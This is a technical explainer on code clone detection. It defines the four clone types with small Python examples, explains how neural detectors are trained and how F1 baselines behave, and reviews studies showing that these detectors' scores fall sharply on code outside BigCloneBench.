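# Surface and semantic code clones: why learned detectors score near-perfectly on one and falter on the other

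## What code clones are and how models learn to find them

A code clone is a fragment of a program that duplicates another fragment, either because a programmer copied it or because two programmers wrote different code for the same job. According to Roy and Cordy's *Benchmarks for Software Clone Detection*, clones typically make up 7 to 24 percent of a software system, and in some systems as much as half. Copying saves time and reuses working code, but it also spreads bugs, and whoever fixes one copy has to find the rest. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at Microsoft in which developers found a snippet that could corrupt a program's memory, searched for clones of it, and found three more snippets that could do similar damage.

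A clone detector is a program or trained model that decides whether two code fragments are clones. Tools that compare text have worked well on copied code for years. Code that does the same job but is written differently is harder to detect, so researchers have turned to neural networks trained on labelled pairs of fragments. These networks score near-perfectly on the usual benchmarks but much lower on code from elsewhere.

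The difference between copied and rewritten code is easy to confuse with the difference between programming tasks that had labelled clone pairs in the training data and tasks that had none. A detector that does well on rewritten code for familiar tasks can still fail on a new task.

### Four types of clone and one look-alike

A clone pair is two fragments that count as similar under some stated definition. Researchers usually sort clone pairs into four types, and a very small function is enough to show all of them. This one, in the language Python, goes through a list and adds up the numbers greater than zero:

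```
def sum_positive(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

Given the list 3, −5, 4, it returns 7. A Type-1 clone differs from the original only in layout and comments:

```
def sum_positive(numbers):
    total = 0    # running sum
    for n in numbers:
        if n > 0: total += n
    return total
```

In a Type-2 clone the names, or fixed values such as numbers, may differ as well:

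```
def add_gains(amounts):
    result = 0
    for a in amounts:
        if a > 0:
            result += a
    return result
```

A Type-3 clone has statements added, removed or changed. Here the extra line deals with an empty list straight away, which makes no difference to the answer:

```
def sum_positive(numbers):
    if not numbers: return 0
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > 0:
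            total += n
    return total
```

These first three types are surface clones: their text or syntax is alike. A Type-4 clone, or semantic clone, does the same job in differently written code:

```
def positive_total(values):
    return sum(v for v in values if v > 0)
```

Now take the original again and reverse one comparison sign:

```
def sum_positive(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
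        if n < 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

This version adds up the negative numbers, so for 3, −5, 4 it returns −5. It is a look-alike non-clone, a fragment with nearly the same text as the original but different behaviour.

Counting shared tokens measures how closely each version resembles the original. Tokens are the names, keywords, numbers, brackets and operators that make up a program. The original has 24. The first overlap column below shows the number of tokens each version shares with the original, including repeats, divided by the token count of the longer of the two. The second shows the same measure after every name is replaced with the same placeholder, so that renaming doesn't affect the result.

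| Version | Tokens | Shared with original | Overlap | Overlap, names ignored | Same behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatted (Type 1) | 24 | 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| Renamed (Type 2) | 24 | 15 | 0.63 | 1.00 | yes |
| Line added (Type 3) | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.80 | yes |
| Rewritten (Type 4) | 19 | 10 | 0.42 | 0.71 | yes |
| Sign reversed (look-alike non-clone) | 24 | 23 | 0.96 | 0.96 | no |

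By both measures, the look-alike's text is far closer to the original than the semantic clone's is, so no similarity cut-off can be set that accepts the rewritten function and rejects the one with the reversed sign. The ten tokens the rewritten function shares with the original are keywords, punctuation, the "greater than" sign and the zero, which also appear in many unrelated functions.

Counting shared tokens works for surface clones and needs no training. *SourcererCC* (Sajnani, Saini and colleagues, 2015) presents a token-based detector for the first three clone types. The detector looks up candidate clones in an index instead of comparing every block with every other, and it handled 250 million lines of code on a standard workstation.

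Type 3 allows changed statements, so under the usual definition the original and its sign-reversed look-alike, which differ in one statement, are a Type-3 clone pair. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, point out that Type 3 does not require similar behaviour. They cite an older definition in which the programmer changes the copy "to tailor it to some new function". Whether the pair counts as a clone therefore depends on what the label is for. A search for copied code should find the pair, but semantic clone detection should reject it because it is supposed to identify interchangeable functions.

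The definition of Type 4 is also imprecise. Roy and Cordy require "the same computation", yet they also speak of functionality that is "identical or similar". Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Code Clones with Graph Neural Network and Flow-Augmented Abstract Syntax Tree*, give bubble sort and quick sort as a typical Type-4 pair, though the two may order records with equal keys differently. In the small example above, the loop and the one-line version always agree on whole numbers, but for ten copies of 0.1, recent versions of Python return 0.9999999999999999 from the loop and 1.0 from the built-in sum. Most people would still call them clones, so a Type-4 label depends on a judgement about which differences matter.

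BigCloneBench, the Java benchmark that most researchers use to train and test learned detectors, contains more than eight million labelled clone pairs. The labels are based on human judgements of single methods (Java's name for functions), not pairs. A script sorts the pairs into types using only their text. According to Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, it removes comments, standardises the layout and measures the share of lines or tokens that two methods have in common. Pairs that score below 0.5 and are not simply renamed copies go into a category called "Weakly Type-3/Type-4", which contains 95 percent of all the clone pairs. Wang and colleagues, like many others, treat this category as the semantic clones, so a semantic clone on this benchmark is a pair with a clone label and low textual overlap.

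### How a detector learns from labelled pairs

Liu, Lin and colleagues, in *Can Neural Clone Detection Generalize to Unseen Functionalities?*, write down the design that most neural detectors share:

match(c, c′) = F(Φ(c), Φ(c′))

Here c and c′ are the two fragments. Φ is a neural network that turns a fragment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. F computes a similarity score from the two embeddings, and the detector labels the pair a clone if the score exceeds a threshold δ. F is often cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *UniXcoder* (2022) uses cosine similarity, while *GraphCodeBERT* (2020) uses the dot product, which also depends on the embeddings' magnitudes.

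The alternative is for one network to process both fragments together, so that it can match parts of one with parts of the other before producing a score. This takes more computation. OJClone is a benchmark of student programs in C, where two solutions to the same problem count as clones. A commonly used portion of it has 7,500 programs, which make about 28 million pairs. A network that processes fragments jointly has to run once for every pair, while one that embeds them separately runs only 7,500 times, followed by quick comparisons of the embeddings.

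Detectors also differ in the form of the code that they take in:

- CodeBERT reads code as a plain sequence of tokens, much as a language model reads a sentence.
- ASTNN reads a sequence of small syntax trees, one for each statement. (A syntax tree is a diagram of the code's grammar, with a loop as a branch and its contents as smaller branches.)
- Graph-based detectors read a graph whose links trace the order in which statements run or the path of a variable from one use to the next. The one that Wang and colleagues built adds such links to a syntax tree.

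The second and third designs add structure to bring the input closer to what the program does. In the running example, a data-flow link joins one use of "total" to the next, whatever the variable's name. But the added structure still only describes the source code, and none of these detectors runs the program.

CodeBERT is trained on code and documentation before researchers adapt it to detect clones. In *CodeBERT*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained a network of 125 million parameters on about 2.1 million functions with documentation and 6.4 million without, in six programming languages. In one exercise, they hid 15 percent of the tokens and the network had to fill them in. In another, they replaced some tokens with plausible substitutes and the network had to identify which ones. Neither exercise involved identifying clones. To turn the network into a clone detector, researchers join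 two code fragments with a separator token, take the single vector the network produces for the pair, and train a small classifier on top of it, as Kitsios and colleagues explain. Developers call this second round of training fine-tuning.

ASTNN shows what the labels do during training. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Novel Neural Source Code Representation based on Abstract Syntax Tree*, the network embeds each fragment, takes the absolute difference of the two embeddings and squeezes a weighted sum of the result into a score ŷ between 0 and 1. The label y is 1 for a clone pair and 0 for a non-clone pair. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

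−[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

For a clone pair, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a score of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.61. After each batch of pairs, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss. Over many batches, the scores of clone pairs move towards 1 and those of non-clone pairs towards 0. The graph-based detector of Wang and colleagues instead uses the squared difference between score and label as its loss, for the same purpose. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5.

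The loss formula contains only a score and a label, with no term for what the code does when it runs. If an incidental feature of the text predicts the label in the training data, a network can lower the loss by relying on that feature just as well as by recognising that two pieces of code behave the same. Such a feature is called a shortcut, and you can't tell from the loss alone whether a network has found one.

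*Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026) includes a small test of whether a pre-trained model, which has already seen a lot of code, still needs labelled training to detect clones. The test used functions in Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains. CodeBERT without fine-tuning gave every pair a similarity of at least 0.9, which left no useful room for a threshold. Newer models may do better. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) takes embeddings from inside two general language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, without any clone training. It finds that certain layers detect semantic clones considerably better than others, and better than asking the model directly. This method still uses a validation set of labelled pairs to choose the threshold, because a raw similarity of 0.9 means little without knowing how the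 same model scores non-clones.

### Precision, recall and the score for always saying yes

Suppose a test set has 100 clone pairs and 100 non-clone pairs. A detector flags 90 pairs as clones, of which 80 really are. Its precision, the share of flagged pairs that are clones, is 80/90, or 0.89. Its recall, the share of clones that it flags, is 80/100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which sits closer to the lower one than an ordinary average would. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, write it in terms of counts:

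F1 = 2tp / (2tp + fp + fn)

where tp is the number of clones flagged, fp the number of non-clones flagged by mistake and fn the number of clones missed. In the example that is 160 / (160 + 10 + 20), or 0.84.

Correctly rejected non-clones appear nowhere in the formula, and this has a consequence that is easy to overlook. Take a detector that calls every pair a clone. If clones make up a share p of n pairs, then tp = pn, fp = (1 − p)n and fn = 0, so

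F1 = 2pn / (2pn + (1 − p)n) = 2p / (1 + p)

With equal numbers of clones and non-clones, p is 0.5 and this always-yes baseline has an F1 of 0.667. A fair coin would get about 0.5. Lipton and colleagues prove that always predicting yes maximizes F1 for a classifier that cannot tell its cases apart.

The baseline F1, from answering yes to every pair, depends heavily on p, the share of pairs that are clones. Zhang and colleagues put that share at 6.6 percent in their OJClone sample and 95.7 percent among the labelled pairs of BigCloneBench, which gives baselines of 0.12 and 0.98. An F1 of 0.9 would be a strong result on the OJClone sample but worse than answering yes every time on the BigCloneBench pairs. This is one good reason researchers often draw balanced samples from BigCloneBench.

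A detector's score also changes with p, even if the detector itself stays the same. The detector from the worked example finds 80 percent of clones and wrongly flags 10 percent of non-clones. On 100 clone pairs and 1,900 non-clone pairs, it would raise 190 false alarms instead of 10. Its precision would drop to 0.30, and its F1 would drop from 0.84 to 0.43. So before interpreting a drop in score between two datasets, one has to check that they contain similar shares of clones.

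In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, all three detectors had an F1 score of 1.00 on Type-1 clones from BigCloneBench. On Type-4 clones, ASTNN scored 0.94, an earlier tree-based network named CDLH scored 0.81, and an older design, RAE+, scored 0.66. The gap between copied and rewritten code was wide for the oldest model and had nearly closed for the newest, at least on this benchmark. The researchers sampled 20,000 clone pairs and 20,000 non-clone pairs for the Type-4 comparison, so a detector that labeled every pair a clone would score 0.667, slightly more than RAE+. RAE+ had still learned something, since its precision was 0.76 and labeling every pair a clone would give 0.50. Its F1 score was low because it missed too many clones. When an F1 score is close to this baseline, precision and recall are needed to show what went wrong.

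### What Rice's theorem rules out

A perfect detector is mathematically impossible. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can decide from a program's text whether what it computes has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. Some programs compute the same thing as sum_positive and others don't, so no method can decide this correctly for every program.

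No algorithm can detect semantic clones perfectly. If a perfect detector existed, we could use it to determine whether any program P stops on any input x. We would write a function that runs P on x, discards the result, and then does what sum_positive does. This function would be a semantic clone of sum_positive exactly when P stops on x, because otherwise it would never return. The detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs. Kitsios and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that semantic clone detection allows only approximate solutions.

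Rice's theorem doesn't explain the poor scores that learned detectors get on unfamiliar code. It applies to a method that must be right for every possible program, including ones built to defeat it, and it doesn't determine how often a detector must fail on the programs that people write. Rice added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The typical case can be much easier than the worst case. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* proves that, for one standard model of computation, a fast procedure settles the halting problem for almost all programs as their size grows. Random programs for an abstract machine are very different from Java methods, so this result doesn't predict how well clone detection can work, but it does show that an undecidable problem can be easy in most cases.

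The theorem also applies to every benchmark, so deciding equivalence in general is as impossible for the kind of code in BigCloneBench, where detectors score above 0.9, as for the code on which the same detectors do badly. To blame undecidability for the drop, one would have to show that the second dataset has many more intractable pairs. Short functions that copy files or sort lists are unlikely to be intractable, since a programmer can usually tell what they do by reading them.

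## How far scores fall outside the training benchmark

On BigCloneBench itself, neural detectors now score almost as well on rewritten code as on copied code. Their scores on both kinds fall when the test code comes from elsewhere.

### Copied and rewritten code on BigCloneBench

Wei and Li (2017), in *Supervised Deep Features for Software Functional Clone Detection*, presented CDLH, a network that reads syntax trees, and compared it with older tools such as the token-counting SourcererCC. Three years later, Fu, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *An ensemble learning approach for software semantic clone detection*, tried something simpler on the same benchmark. They turned each fragment into a list of 100 numbers learned from its tokens and passed the two lists to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. The F1 scores by clone type were:

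| Clone type | SourcererCC | CDLH | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Type 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Type 3, 70% similar or more | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Type 3, 50 to 70% similar | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Type 4, under 50% similar | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

SourcererCC detects renamed code but fails once two fragments share less than 70 percent of their text. CDLH's score drops by about a fifth between Type 1 and Type 4. The random forest's score barely drops, even though its input omits the syntax tree, so BigCloneBench's Type-4 pairs may be easier than their label suggests. Fu and colleagues also drew their training and test pairs from the same ten functionalities, so their result applies only to rewritten code for tasks seen in training.

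CodeBERT's recall also falls outside its training benchmark. In *CodeBERT for code clone detection*, Arshad, Abid and Shamail (2022) measured an average recall of 100 percent on Type 1 clones and 96 percent on Type 4. Recall fell much more on other data, by 15 percent on SemanticCloneBench and by 40 percent on methods from Android apps. Further fine-tuning raised recall on these two sets by 22 and 30 percent, so CodeBERT could learn the new material once it had labels.

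### New tasks in familiar code

A new dataset differs from BigCloneBench in its tasks, in who wrote the code, and in what counts as a clone. Measuring the effect of new tasks alone requires keeping the other two the same.

In 2019, Yu, Lam and colleagues came close to testing a detector outside its training benchmark in *Neural Detection of Semantic Code Clones via Tree-Based Convolution*, by testing it on unseen problems from the same benchmark, OJClone. They trained a network on student solutions to the first 15 problems, and it scored an F1 of 0.99 on other solutions to those problems. On solutions to later problems, tested in six batches of 15 problems each, its F1 fell to between 0.25 and 0.36. A variant that builds each name's representation from its letters, which lets it represent unfamiliar names usefully, scored 0.40 to 0.56.

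The language, the source of the programs and the definition of a clone stay the same, so most of the loss presumably comes from the change of tasks. Some may come from the similarity threshold, which Yu and colleagues carried over from the first 15 problems. A detector that always answered yes would score only 0.12, so their network had learned something that applies to new problems, but far less than one would expect from a score of 0.99.

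Other researchers have found similar drops. Liu and colleagues found one for several detectors on unseen functionalities. *Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT* (Sonnekalb, Gruner and colleagues, 2022) reports one between different parts of BigCloneBench. Kitsios and colleagues measured one for six recent models.

### Eight detectors on four other datasets

In *Zero-shot Evaluation of Deep Learning for Java Code Clone Detection*, Heinze (2026) trained five neural detectors on a standard portion of BigCloneBench and then ran them, without further training, on four other Java datasets. CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5 are pre-trained transformers, and FA-AST+GMN is the graph-based detector of Wang and colleagues.

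Heinze also ran three conventional tools, which need no training. NiCad standardises the layout and names in two fragments and measures how much text they share in the same order. NIL does something similar with short runs of tokens. StoneDetector compares summaries of which statements must run before which others.

The four new datasets define clones and non-clones in different ways:

- SemanticCloneBench pairs answers to the same Stack Overflow question. Heinze used 1,000 such pairs and made 1,000 non-clones by combining snippets from different pairs, as Arshad and colleagues had done.
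- SeSaMe contains pairs of methods from large open-source projects whose documentation is similar. People rated how alike the methods are in their goals, operations and effects. Heinze kept the pairs with a clear majority verdict, which left 66 clones and 546 non-clones.
- FEMPD contains 1,342 pairs of methods with equal behaviour and 852 pairs without.
- Project CodeNet is a collection of programming-contest entries. Two accepted solutions to one problem are a clone pair, and solutions to different problems are a non-clone pair. Heinze drew 1,000 of each.

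The table gives the F1 scores. Its first row is the always-yes baseline, calculated from the numbers of clones and non-clones in each test set.

| Detector | BigCloneBench | SemanticCloneBench | SeSaMe | FEMPD | Project CodeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| CodeBERT | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
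| UniXcoder | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| CodeT5 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| FA-AST+GMN | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| NiCad | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| NIL | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| StoneDetector | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

The five neural detectors average 0.94 on BigCloneBench and 0.53 on the other datasets. (Heinze gives the fall as about 41 percent, which is the difference in points. Relative to the starting score it is 44 percent.)

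On SemanticCloneBench, FEMPD and Project CodeNet, none of the five neural detectors beats the always-yes baseline. CodeBERT matches it on FEMPD because it also labels nearly every pair a clone, flagging 97 percent of the clones and, judging by its precision, more than 90 percent of the non-clones. On SeSaMe, where clones are scarce and the baseline is low, every neural detector except CodeT5 beats the baseline, but NiCad and NIL do better than all five.

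CodeBERT's F1 fell outside BigCloneBench because it wrongly flagged far more non-clones, not because the datasets have different shares of clones. On BigCloneBench, it had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.92, and wrongly flagged about 1.3 percent of the non-clones. With the same recall and the same rate of wrong flags, its F1 would have been about 0.97 on SemanticCloneBench and 0.93 on SeSaMe. Instead, it wrongly flagged nearly two thirds of the non-clones in each, and its F1 was 0.62 and 0.26. Heinze reports that Arshad and colleagues got almost the same result with CodeBERT on SemanticCloneBench, so that result doesn't depend on a single training run. Their precision was 0.53 and their F1 was 0.61, compared with the new figures of 0.54 and 0.62.

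The part of the fall that comes from new tasks is harder to determine. FEMPD draws on the same collection of open-source Java code as BigCloneBench but defines clones much more strictly. BigCloneBench counts two methods as clones if, for example, both copy a file in some way, while FEMPD requires that they behave the same, so a detector could apply the BigCloneBench definition perfectly and still lose points on FEMPD.

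### What the detectors can still tell apart

CodeT5 has the lowest F1 of the neural detectors on SemanticCloneBench, 0.41, but it still separates clones from non-clones to some extent. Its precision is 0.78, where flagging pairs at random would give 0.50. It flagged 28 percent of the clones and about 8 percent of the non-clones. CodeBERT, with an F1 of 0.62, flagged 74 percent of the clones and 63 percent of the non-clones. CodeT5 separates the two groups better, and its F1 is lower only because it flags so few pairs.

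All five neural detectors have a precision higher than the share of clones in each of the four new datasets. The margin is sometimes tiny. On Project CodeNet, half of the pairs are clones and UniXcoder has a precision of 0.51. The margin is largest on SeSaMe, where 11 percent of the pairs are clones and FA-AST+GMN has a precision of 0.61. FA-AST+GMN has the highest precision of the five on every new dataset, even on Project CodeNet, where it finds only 17 percent of the clones and has an F1 of 0.28.

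These figures all depend on each detector's threshold. To remove that dependence, Heinze moved the threshold through its whole range and plotted the share of clones flagged against the share of non-clones wrongly flagged, which gives a ROC curve. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, and the better a detector ranks the pairs, the further its curve rises above that line. UniXcoder and FA-AST+GMN have the best curves among the neural detectors on average. But NiCad, which only compares standardised text, has a better curve than any neural detector on SemanticCloneBench, SeSaMe and Project CodeNet.

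This is surprising because NiCad finds only 2 percent of the clones in SemanticCloneBench at its normal setting, which requires two fragments to share 70 percent of their text after NiCad has replaced every name and fixed value with a placeholder. Two answers to the same question rarely share that much, but they probably share more than answers to unrelated questions, because both may loop over a list or open a file in the same way. In the earlier example, ignoring names raised the overlap between sum_positive and its rewritten version from 0.42 to 0.71. With a lower threshold, NiCad can detect such pairs and raise few false alarms, because the non-clones in SemanticCloneBench and Project CodeNet come from unrelated questions and problems and so rarely look alike.

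A user would need labelled pairs from the new code to find the right threshold for both NiCad and the neural detectors. The curves therefore compare how well the detectors rank pairs. A user who keeps the default settings will get the much lower F1 scores in the table.

Even at its normal setting, NiCad finds 45 percent of the clones in SeSaMe, so nearly half of them must be surface clones. This makes the neural detectors' results there look worse. NiCad flags about 30 of the 66 clone pairs and CodeT5 flags about 7. CodeT5 therefore misses at least 23 pairs that are 70 percent the same after standardisation, which is too similar for heavy rewriting to explain the misses.

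FEMPD is the only dataset where NiCad has no advantage, and all the detectors have similar, poor curves on it. Heinze attributes this to the dataset's focus on functionally equivalent code. The way the pairs were chosen probably matters too. FEMPD's creators grouped methods with matching signatures (the types of their inputs and outputs), ran generated tests to find methods that behaved alike, and checked those pairs by hand. The non-clones are pairs that passed the tests but failed the manual check, so they are much harder to reject than pairs of unrelated snippets. NiCad's precision on FEMPD is 0.62, almost exactly the share of pairs in the dataset that are clones.

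Alam, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Are Classical Clone Detectors Good Enough For the AI Era?*, also found that conventional tools perform well. They tested nine of them on BigCloneBench, SemanticCloneBench and GPTCloneBench, a set of clones generated by the language model GPT-3. The tools remained considerably effective on the GPT-3 clones, especially the tools that are good at standardising code before they compare it, though some tools' results varied notably between benchmarks. According to Heinze, CodeBERT and ASTNN had higher recall than the conventional tools in this comparison, but their precision was only 0.51 to 0.54.

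### Both gaps in one experiment

Choi, Fuke and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Generalizability of Deep Learning-based Clone Detectors*, trained detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another, using BigCloneBench and two sets of contest programs, one from Google Code Jam and one from CodeNet. They broke some of the results down by clone type. When they trained on BigCloneBench and tested on the contest programs, ASTNN's F1 fell from 0.94 to about 0.66 and CodeBERT's from 0.90 to about 0.64. Half of the contest pairs are clones, so a detector that labeled every pair a clone would have an F1 of 0.667. Both detectors scored at or just below that.

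To see whether the detectors could still tell clones from non-clones, Choi and colleagues also calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (tp × tn − fp × fn) / √((tp + fp)(tp + fn)(tn + fp)(tn + fn))

Here tn is the number of non-clones correctly rejected, which F1 leaves out. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to the labels. On the contest programs it was at most 0.03 for ASTNN and 0.10 for CodeBERT. A third detector, CCLearner, had the lowest F1 scores, 0.11 and 0.36, but the highest coefficients, 0.16 and 0.30. Like CodeT5 in Heinze's tests, it flagged too few pairs for a good F1 but separated clones from non-clones better.

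Choi and colleagues then did the reverse, training on contest programs and testing on each clone type in BigCloneBench. These are the coefficients after training on Google Code Jam:

| Clone type in BigCloneBench | CCLearner | ASTNN | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Type 2 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Type 3, 70 to 90% similar | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Type 3, 50 to 70% similar | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
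| Under 50% similar | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Outside their training benchmark, CCLearner and ASTNN still recognise most copied code but perform poorly on rewritten code. When ASTNN was both trained and tested on BigCloneBench, it did nearly as well on rewritten code as on copies, so that performance didn't carry over from one benchmark to another. ASTNN provides only weak evidence of this, however, because its F1 was only 0.52 even on Google Code Jam itself.

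CodeBERT scored 0.998 on Google Code Jam, but on BigCloneBench it could not distinguish even exact copies from non-clones. It may still have flagged the copies, since its coefficient was near zero and a detector that flags nearly everything gets the same result. Its results probably differ from CCLearner's because the two take different inputs. CCLearner's network receives eight numbers that measure how similarly two fragments use different kinds of token, so an exact copy is easy to identify whatever the task. CodeBERT has to learn from the labels that identical text means a clone, and contest entries by different programmers probably contain few examples of that.

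### When clones are rare

Clones are far rarer in a real codebase than in any of these test sets. Chochlov, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection*, searched a version of BigCloneBench's source code containing 306,290 functions of ten lines or more. Those functions form about 46.9 billion pairs, of which roughly 8.4 million, or about one in 5,600, are known clones. The true share is somewhat higher because nobody has labelled all the clones.

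If a detector finds a share r of the clones and wrongly flags a share f of the non-clones, and clones make up a share p of all pairs, then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

On Heinze's BigCloneBench test, CodeBERT has an F1 of 0.94, with a recall of 0.96 and a false positive rate of 0.013. Suppose it did as well on all 46.9 billion pairs, where there are about 5,600 non-clone pairs for each clone pair. For each clone pair, it would wrongly flag about 73 non-clone pairs (0.013 × 5,600). Its precision would then be 0.96 / (0.96 + 73), or 1.3 percent.

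CodeBERT could wrongly flag at most about one in 5,800 non-clones if half of its reports are to be correct. None of Heinze's four new datasets is big enough to confirm a rate that low, since the largest has only 1,000 non-clones. A detector that raised no false alarms on those 1,000 could still wrongly flag as many as 0.3 percent of non-clones overall (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval), which would mean 17 false alarms for every clone pair in the codebase.

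Chochlov and colleagues embed each function once, look up its nearest neighbours, and rank the resulting pairs by similarity, which avoids judging every pair. They searched BigCloneBench's code this way with nine models, including a version of CodeBERT already trained on BigCloneBench. Every model found all the Type-1 clones but just 1 percent of the clones with less than 50 percent textual similarity. The models clearly ranked copied code first, but part of the shortfall comes from limits on the search, which returned at most 100 neighbours per function and 3 million pairs in total, fewer than half the number of known clones.

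The researchers then tried three of the models on commercial code, comparing a company's 13 million lines of C and C++ with 300 million lines of open-source code. A company expert went through the 1,390 highest-ranked pairs from each model and decided which were clones:

| Model | True clones | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned on BigCloneBench | 213 | 15% |
| CuBERT | 251 | 18% |
| CodeT5+ (110 million parameters) | 552 | 40% |

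Combining the rankings of two models raised the best precision to 47 percent. A precision of 40 percent is far better than chance because clones are rare in a large codebase, but six out of ten reports are still wrong. Nobody knows how many clones the code contains, so there is no recall figure. The results also don't separate surface clones from semantic ones, so they don't show which kind the models had trouble with.

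BigCloneBench would have been a poor guide to which model to use on the company's code. CodeT5+ ranked seventh of nine for average recall when searching BigCloneBench, one place behind CodeBERT, but it found more than twice as many clones as CodeBERT in the company's code. It had ranked first on two small sets of C and C++ clones that the company's experts had compiled.

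## The view that models match names and library calls

The simplest explanation for these drops is that detectors learn which words go with which task. A Java method that computes an MD5 checksum usually contains the word "MessageDigest", the name of the library class that computes it, and a method that copies a file rarely does. A network can learn to label a pair as clones when both fragments contain the word and as non-clones when only one does. It would then get most pairs right without taking account of what the code does.

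This view can account for both the high scores and the low ones. Two programmers who write different code to copy a file still use many of the same class names, so on familiar tasks rewritten code is nearly as easy to detect as copied code. On a new task the useful words are different, and the training data don't show which ones they are. The networks may well be capable of something better, since the view only requires that matching words was enough to bring the training loss close to zero.

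Counting shared tokens without training works much less well. SourcererCC does this, and its F1 on BigCloneBench's Type-4 clones is close to zero because two rewritten methods share too few tokens overall. A trained network can give "MessageDigest" a large weight and "int" almost none, but it learns those weights from the tasks in its training data, and they help little with other tasks.

### A separate vocabulary for each task

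Yu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing and Improving an Evaluation Dataset for Detecting Semantic Code Clones*, trace the problem to the way BigCloneBench was built. For each functionality, the benchmark's creators wrote a specification and a sample method. They picked out keywords and code patterns that seemed intrinsic to the sample, searched 25,000 Java projects for them, and checked the results by hand. This kept the checking manageable, but a method that did the same job without those keywords or patterns was unlikely to become a candidate.

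The script that sorts clone pairs into types doesn't correct for this. According to Yu and colleagues, it replaces every name with the same placeholder before it measures similarity. A pair can therefore count as Type 4 because its lines differ, even if its names are nearly the same. In an example they give, both methods use File, FileInputStream, FileOutputStream and IOException, and share the variable names "fis" and "fos".

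To measure how much vocabulary differs between tasks, they listed the 20 most common identifiers (names of variables, methods and types) for each task. For each pair of tasks, they divided the number of names on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.038 for the ten functionalities in their version of BigCloneBench and 0.469 for the problems in OJClone. With lists of 20, that is about 1.5 shared names on BigCloneBench and 13 on OJClone. Students write their OJClone solutions from scratch and tend to call a loop variable "i" whatever the problem.

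Name overlap between BigCloneBench tasks varies widely around the average. Of the 45 pairs of tasks, 25 have no name in common on the published lists. But copying a file and decompressing a zip archive share 13 of their 20 names, as many as two typical OJClone problems do. A detector that relied on names should confuse those two tasks far more often than it confuses bubble sort with logging in to a file server. Breaking down a detector's errors by pairs of tasks would be an easy way to test the view.

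### A model that reads only a set of words

Yu and colleagues then built a deliberately crude detector to see how far words alone would go. It works as follows:

1. A parser turns the method into a syntax tree, and the program collects the label of every node. Some labels are words from the code, such as "copy" or "src", and others are grammatical terms, such as "ForStatement".
2. The program removes duplicates. This leaves a set of labels, with no record of their order, how often they occurred or how they were nested.
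3. Each label becomes a list of numbers. The model multiplies every list by the same matrix, which gives 100 new numbers per label.
4. For each of the 100 positions, the model keeps the largest value found among all the labels. These 100 values are the fragment's embedding.
5. The model compares two embeddings by cosine similarity. Training pushes the result towards 1 for clones and −1 for non-clones, and a separate set of labelled pairs determines the threshold.

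In symbols, position k of the embedding is

Φₖ(c) = max over t in S(c) of (wₖ · eₜ + bₖ)

where S(c) is the set of labels in fragment c, eₜ is the list of numbers for label t, and wₖ and bₖ are learned weights. Each position works as a detector for a group of words. Its value is high if at least one of those words appears anywhere in the method.

Swapping two names can produce a pair that this model must get wrong. If a method copies the file "src" to the file "dest", swapping the two names throughout its body makes it copy in the opposite direction and overwrite the file it was supposed to preserve. The set of labels stays the same, so the model gives the two versions a similarity of exactly 1.

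Yu and colleagues compared this linear model with ASTNN, the graph-based detector FA-AST, and TBCCD, the tree-based network that Yu, Lam and colleagues had tested on unseen OJClone problems in 2019. FA-AST handles only Java, so it has no score on OJClone. The scores for the baselines that always answer yes are calculated from the share of pairs that are clones, which is 13.7 percent in BigCloneBench and 6.7 percent in OJClone.

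| Detector | F1 on BigCloneBench | F1 on OJClone |
|---|---|---|
| ASTNN | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| TBCCD | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| FA-AST | 0.96 | – |
| Linear model | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Always yes | 0.24 | 0.13 |

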